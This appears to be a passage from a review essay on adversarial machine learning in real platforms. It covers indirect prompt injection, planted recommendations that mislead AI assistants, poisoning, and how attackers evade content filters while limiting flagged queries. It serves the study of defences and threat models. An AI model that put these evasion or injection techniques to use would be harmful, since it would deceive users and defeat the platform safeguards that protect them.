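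None of these methods is complete, and adaptive attacks have beaten most published defences of this kind. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says indirect prompt injection isn't a problem a company can solve once and forget.

Even a perfect defence against injected instructions would let the recommendation for Sol Azteca through. The text is visible, so comparing the file with an image of the page finds no discrepancy. It tells readers to choose the restaurant, as many honest reviews do. Marking it as untrusted doesn't help much, because the assistant has to get its restaurant tips from untrusted pages. The model would have to check whether the restaurant exists and is any good, which it can't do from the sentence alone.

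In *Counter-GEO-Bench*, Zheng, Zhao and Yang (2026) rewrote web documents to contain targeted misinformation and tested three ready-made safeguards, including Granite Guardian and Llama Guard 3, using 247 questions and three language models. The best result was a 5.7% relative reduction in the attack success rate. If 40 of 100 attacks had succeeded without a safeguard, about 38 would still have succeeded with it. These safeguards look for content that breaks a policy, such as threats or instructions for making weapons, but a fluent false statement about a product doesn't break any of those policies.

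A filter built for this kind of misinformation reduced the success rate by 47.6% with almost no loss in answer quality. That would leave about 21 successes out of 40. This is a large improvement, but Zheng and colleagues designed both the filter and the test, and an attacker who knew about the filter might get more claims past it.

One standard defence against optimised attacks discards passages with high perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, because text produced by optimisation is often garbled. Zhang and colleagues found that their planted recommendations had lower perplexity than ordinary Reddit comments because a language model had written them, so the filter would have kept them and discarded real people's opinions. Comparing finished reports was no more useful, since a report with one false recommendation looks almost identical to the same report without it.

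Refusing to use sites where anyone can post stops this attack. Zhang and colleagues say it makes reports worse, but the average quality score in their test fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They suspect the score doesn't capture what readers lose when reports leave out first-hand experience. They may be right, but for questions about medicines or investments, the loss would probably be worth accepting. Blocking these sites wouldn't stop an attacker with their own website, such as the one Lasso used.

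Search companies can also act against the pages themselves. Google now applies its spam rules to manipulation of AI answers, according to *Google Extends Spam Enforcement to AI-Generated Answers; Cornell Research Reveals Detection Challenge*, a post by the marketing agency Truelogic. Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) reports that Anthropic favours training models to judge how far to trust a source. That would address false information directly, but the model would need reliable evidence about sites it has never encountered.

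An assistant could also require two sources before it reports something as serious as a death. DuckDuckGo's summary cited two websites, so it would have passed a simple version of that test. The assistant would also have to check that both pages support the claim and that they didn't copy it from each other or from the same joke on Reddit.

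## Why research and platform practice have stayed apart

Spammers, advertisers and pranksters have misled live systems with false votes, blurred pictures and jokes on Reddit, while much of the research has studied small, computed changes to images. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argued that this mismatch exists across the whole field. They doubted that criminals use gradients, the slopes from which such changes are computed. Four of the six researchers worked for companies, including David Freeman of Meta. The team searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harm reports, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples.

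### Three cases from industry

Facebook's spam detector, the subject of the first case study, has four layers. The upper layers block attacks carried out at scale, such as somebody testing thousands of variations, and don't necessarily use machine learning. Deep learning models, the target in most research, help mainly in the last layer, which few events reach.

If each of four layers stopped half of the spam that reached it, one spam message in 16 would get through. An attack that completely fooled the last layer would raise this only to one in eight. But layers don't always work independently. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues showed that in Gmail, fooling the model that identifies file types could keep a malicious file from reaching the right scanner.

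The second case is the phishing detector described in NIST's taxonomy. It gave uncertain results for roughly 9,000 samples in July 2022. (NIST gives 4,600, possibly counting only those that turned out to be phishing.) Most of these pages differed from anything in the training data. In a small group of the others, the researchers found cropping, masking and blurring, which had been known for decades.

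The last case is a 2021 contest in which teams altered phishing pages to get them past a detector, using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-place team needed 608 and was the first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal might well prefer the quicker method, but research papers usually count an attack's queries and leave out the time people spend on it.

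None of this proves that real attackers never compute gradients, as Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), which reused 100 of the phishing pages, points out that only the attackers could confirm how they made them. Attackers can also get similar results without gradients. In reply to the same objection, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues suggest that someone attacking Gmail could try random changes and keep the best ones.

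Later papers have repeated the claim. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, note that the 2013 paper by Szegedy's group has more than 18,000 citations, but say they know of no documented case in which a malicious gradient-based attack harmed a live system. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar claim about software that detects intruders in computer networks. Both papers cite Apruzzese and colleagues, so they are not fully independent evidence.

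### How much access outsiders get

For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. They asked what outsiders could see or change, and compared the answers with what researchers assume about six attacks: poisoning, backdoors, evasion, and three that copy a model or reveal something about its training data.

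The conditions for each attack existed somewhere in the sample, but often rarely. Only 4.1% of respondents gave outsiders the access to the model and its inputs that evasion with full knowledge requires. For black-box evasion, the figure was 34.6%. The table compares the number of queries that respondents allowed with the number that 11 published black-box attacks needed:

| Queries allowed or needed | Respondents | Published attacks |
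|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |

The remaining 19.1% didn't answer. Grosse and colleagues conclude that research concentrates on the least common situation. The mismatch is smaller than that suggests, though, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works wherever the limit is higher, and about 24% of respondents allowed more than 1,000.

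Research on poisoning was further from practice. In 13 of 16 papers, the attacker altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, whereas most respondents who answered took either very little or a great deal of their data from public sources. This criticism is somewhat weaker since the 250-document study, which poisoned only a tiny fraction of 1% of the data.

The survey relies on respondents' accounts of their own projects. A third of respondents worked at companies with fewer than 50 employees, and many were in healthcare, cybersecurity or the car industry. A social network is more exposed than most such firms because it accepts posts from strangers, who can see whether their posts stay up.

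Respondents who knew more about AI security gave outsiders no less access. Firms may therefore be limiting access for business reasons, and could remove the limits when their products change. Grosse and colleagues warn against treating such limits as permanent protection.

### The price of a flagged upload

Even where a platform allows unlimited uploads, some cost the attacker more than others. Posting a holiday photograph costs almost nothing, but a picture that the filter flags as pornography may cost the user their account. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, write the attacker's cost as

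cost = (all queries × basic cost) + (flagged queries × penalty)

One study found that at least half of the queries in existing attacks would be flagged. The attack with the fewest queries typically needed 328 for one picture, and 244 of those were flagged. If a platform closed an account after five flagged uploads, the attacker would use up 49 accounts on that picture.

The researchers then designed attacks that trigger fewer flags. Suppose an attacker wants to know how strongly to alter a picture and has 1,000 strengths to choose from. Repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining range takes about ten queries, of which perhaps five are flagged. Starting from a version that passes and weakening the change one step at a time could take hundreds of queries, but only the last would be flagged. (The title refers to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall.)

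Methods like this reduced the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. For the attack above, the factor was between 2.1 and 2.5, so the attacker would still lose 20 to 24 accounts per picture. A criminal who buys accounts in bulk may accept that loss, but it would discourage most people.

*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a review of documented evasion cases, found that attackers typically start by getting unlimited queries to the model. Restricting repeated attempts therefore seems to be an easy and useful defence against such attackers, but it does little against someone who prepares the attack on a surrogate model, as the ETH Zurich researchers did with pictures meant to mislead AI assistants.

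### Systems that outsiders can't study

Researchers have few ways to test a whole platform. Companies keep their systems secret, partly because publishing the details would help attackers. Some systems also act only after a delay and combine many kinds of evidence, so an outsider can't tell which component made a decision or whether machine learning was involved.

Building a realistic copy of a platform's system is also difficult, so researchers tend to study single models that they can download. Apruzzese and colleagues examined 1,549 papers from the four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and classified 88 as adversarial machine learning. Of those, 78 considered only deep learning, although Facebook uses a mixture of methods in every layer of its system. Only three gave a cost in money, and only half of the 88 had public code.

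The papers didn't use basic terms consistently. In some, "black-box" meant that the attacker had no similar model to practise on, while in others the attacker had one. A platform's engineers can't tell from the label alone whether a black-box result applies to them.

### A million extra errors a day

Engineers also worry about how a defence will affect ordinary results. For *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals about adopting security measures for machine learning. About two-thirds expected the measures to affect accuracy most, and five had encountered security vulnerabilities in their own projects.

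Among the 12 people, concern about attacks was associated with a background in security but not with one in machine learning. This is weak evidence from a small sample, but it might help explain why model developers give attacks low priority. The academic half of the study surveyed 15 students, not researchers, about security exercises. Its results support teaching the subject through such exercises but provide little evidence of what academics think of industry.

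The concern about accuracy makes sense at a platform's scale. Suppose a platform receives 100 million uploads a day and its classifier labels 95% of them correctly. Replacing it with a robust model that is 94% accurate would add a million errors a day. If a tenth of these led to an appeal and each appeal took a reviewer 30 seconds, the platform would need more than 800 extra hours of review a day.

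Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, work out when such a loss is worth accepting. They assume that the ordinary model misses every attack, that the robust one is as accurate on attacks as on other uploads, and that all errors cost the same. If A is the ordinary model's accuracy and p is the share of uploads that are attacks, the robust model is worthwhile only if its loss of accuracy, z, satisfies

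z < A × p

With a loss of one percentage point, p has to exceed 0.01/0.95, or about 1.05%, so the platform would have to face more than a million attacks a day. The real threshold is probably higher because current robust models still miss many attacks.

The result changes if missing an attack is much worse than other mistakes. If it is 100 times as bad, the robust model prevents about 94 units of harm on average for each attack uploaded, and its million extra errors add one unit each. The robust model then does less harm overall if there are more than about 10,600 attacks a day.

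For comparison, the altered advertisements that researchers found on Tieba and Weibo made up one picture in 930. At that rate, 100 million uploads would include about 108,000 of them, which is below the first threshold and well above the second. But the advertisers used visible edits, so a model trained to resist tiny changes might still miss these advertisements.

### Whether better system design is enough

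Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies don't need robust models because they can reduce the risk in other ways. A company could require a credit card before anyone can query its model, retrain often so that attacks stop working, or have experts check a random sample of decisions. Checking a sample also lets the company estimate p, which it would otherwise have to guess.

Raff and colleagues describe criminals in China who used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a government facial-recognition check and obtained $77 million through false invoices. They suggest registering people in person and giving them a cryptographic key, which seems safer than making the facial recognition slightly harder to fool.

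Raff and colleagues found robust models most useful when attackers have already stolen a model or when the company has to distribute it. Antivirus companies, for example, have to distribute their software, so anyone can install and study it. Researchers did this with a product from Cylance and found text that made malicious files look harmless. Raff and colleagues also recommend more attention to robustness for governments, banks and companies whose models many other firms use.

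The argument fits content platforms less well than most businesses. A social network that asked every user for a credit card would lose much of its audience. Raff and colleagues rate black-box evasion as realistic, and platforms face it every day. They call poisoning unrealistic for the average company, but Gmail has dealt with several large poisoning campaigns. Design changes can still help platforms a great deal, for example when a filter checks the same version of a picture that users see. They help less when an assistant has to interpret a photograph and nothing else in the system can reveal a mistake.

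### What earns a publication

Researchers have their own reasons for studying problems that platforms don't face. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) counted the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. Among papers from security conferences and journals, the ratio was 2.10 to 1.

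Zhang attributes this to unequal standards. An attack paper needs to show only one failure of one system, perhaps under favourable conditions, while a defence has to withstand many attacks, including ones designed against it, without making the system slow or inaccurate. Even then, somebody may break it a year later. Companies also have little reason to publish the defences they use, so the public record is probably incomplete.

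The explanation is plausible, but the overall ratio depends heavily on which reviews are included. If each paper is counted once for every review that cites it, the totals are 787 for attacks and 563 for defences, or 1.40 to 1. Leaving out one review of black-box attacks lowers the ratio to 1.10, and leaving out one on certified robustness instead raises it to 1.92.

More defence papers wouldn't necessarily help platforms either. A new method for resisting changes of 8 levels per pixel counts as defence research, even if no spammer has ever tried such a change. Zhang partly accepts the objection that the real shortage is of people who turn published defences into working systems. The paper doesn't propose specific changes to the incentives.

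### The case for simple benchmarks

The researchers who introduced the standard tests didn't think the tests represented real security problems. According to *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy chose changes of limited size as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped its solution would carry over to other problems. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) describes the tests as tools for basic research, like fruit flies in biology, with little relevance to most practical purposes.

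A simple test on an open model has a clear measure of success and can be repeated. Repeating a test is nearly impossible on a commercial system that changes without notice. Schwinn and colleagues therefore want researchers to prioritize reproducible work on open models over record success rates against commercial ones. They also suggest testing one kind of harm at a time, because a combined score for toxicity, copyright and fairness is hard to interpret. Raff and colleagues have doubts about robust models, but they accept that laboratory attacks reveal what models have learned.

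These are good reasons to keep simple tests, but they don't justify devoting so much of the field's effort to one of them. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) already advised researchers not to focus too heavily on any single simplification. A simple benchmark could just as well cover cropped pictures, reworded posts or false reports.

### The forecast of easy defences

In March 2022, AI4Media, a research project funded by the European Union, published a forecast of how the field would develop. Levacher (2022), in *Roadmap on AI Technologies & Applications for the Media Industry*, expected that within five to ten years new methods for secure AI would mature, cover most common datasets and applications, and be easy for ordinary data scientists to apply.

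The forecast will almost certainly not have come true by March 2027, the early end of that range. The robust classifiers on RobustBench are easy to download but still make many mistakes, and certificates cover only very small changes. Some narrower defences are easy to use, such as checking the hashes of downloaded training pictures, but each stops only one kind of attack.

The field has also taken on harder problems since 2022. *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) argues that progress was slow even against small changes to images, and that security is harder to define, achieve and measure for language models. Unlike an image classifier, a language model has no single task to secure.

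The forecast could still come true by 2032. Levacher also wanted defences to develop as quickly as attacks, and AI agents that can break published defences have so far made that harder. But developers could use the same agents to find weaknesses before they release a defence, which would at least keep others from relying on a weak one.

### Tests closer to a platform's problem

Several critics propose improvements that researchers could adopt without access to a real platform. Debenedetti and colleagues ask researchers to report flagged and total queries separately, so that each platform can apply its own penalties. Grosse and colleagues recommend testing attacks that use fewer than 100 queries, attacks in which the attacker gets no feedback, and attacks that poison less than 10% of the training data. In *SoK*, a review of black-box attacks on image classifiers, Suya, Suri and colleagues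 (2024) sort attackers by whether they can send queries, how detailed the system's answers are, and what data they have. Researchers could avoid much of the confusion over "black-box" by stating all three.

Apruzzese and colleagues want threat models to describe the whole system and to include the cost of people's time. They also see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, since such attackers are the most common. To make real systems easier to study, they suggest that companies pay outsiders who report weaknesses, publish outlines of their systems and make it simpler for academics to work with them.

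Raff and colleagues note that no benchmark is readily available for studying a whole system. One could combine these proposals, for example, by giving an attacker two working days and 20 accounts on a simulated platform that closes each account after five flagged uploads. The attacker could crop, reword, report or compute gradients as they liked. Researchers would count the banned items that reached an audience and that people could still understand without seeing the originals. They would also run the same defences on a million ordinary posts and count the false alarms.

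If the simulated platform and its rules were public, other laboratories could repeat the test and compare defences, as they do with RobustBench. The difficult part would be making the ordinary posts and the attackers realistic, and researchers would probably need data and advice from a platform to do that.
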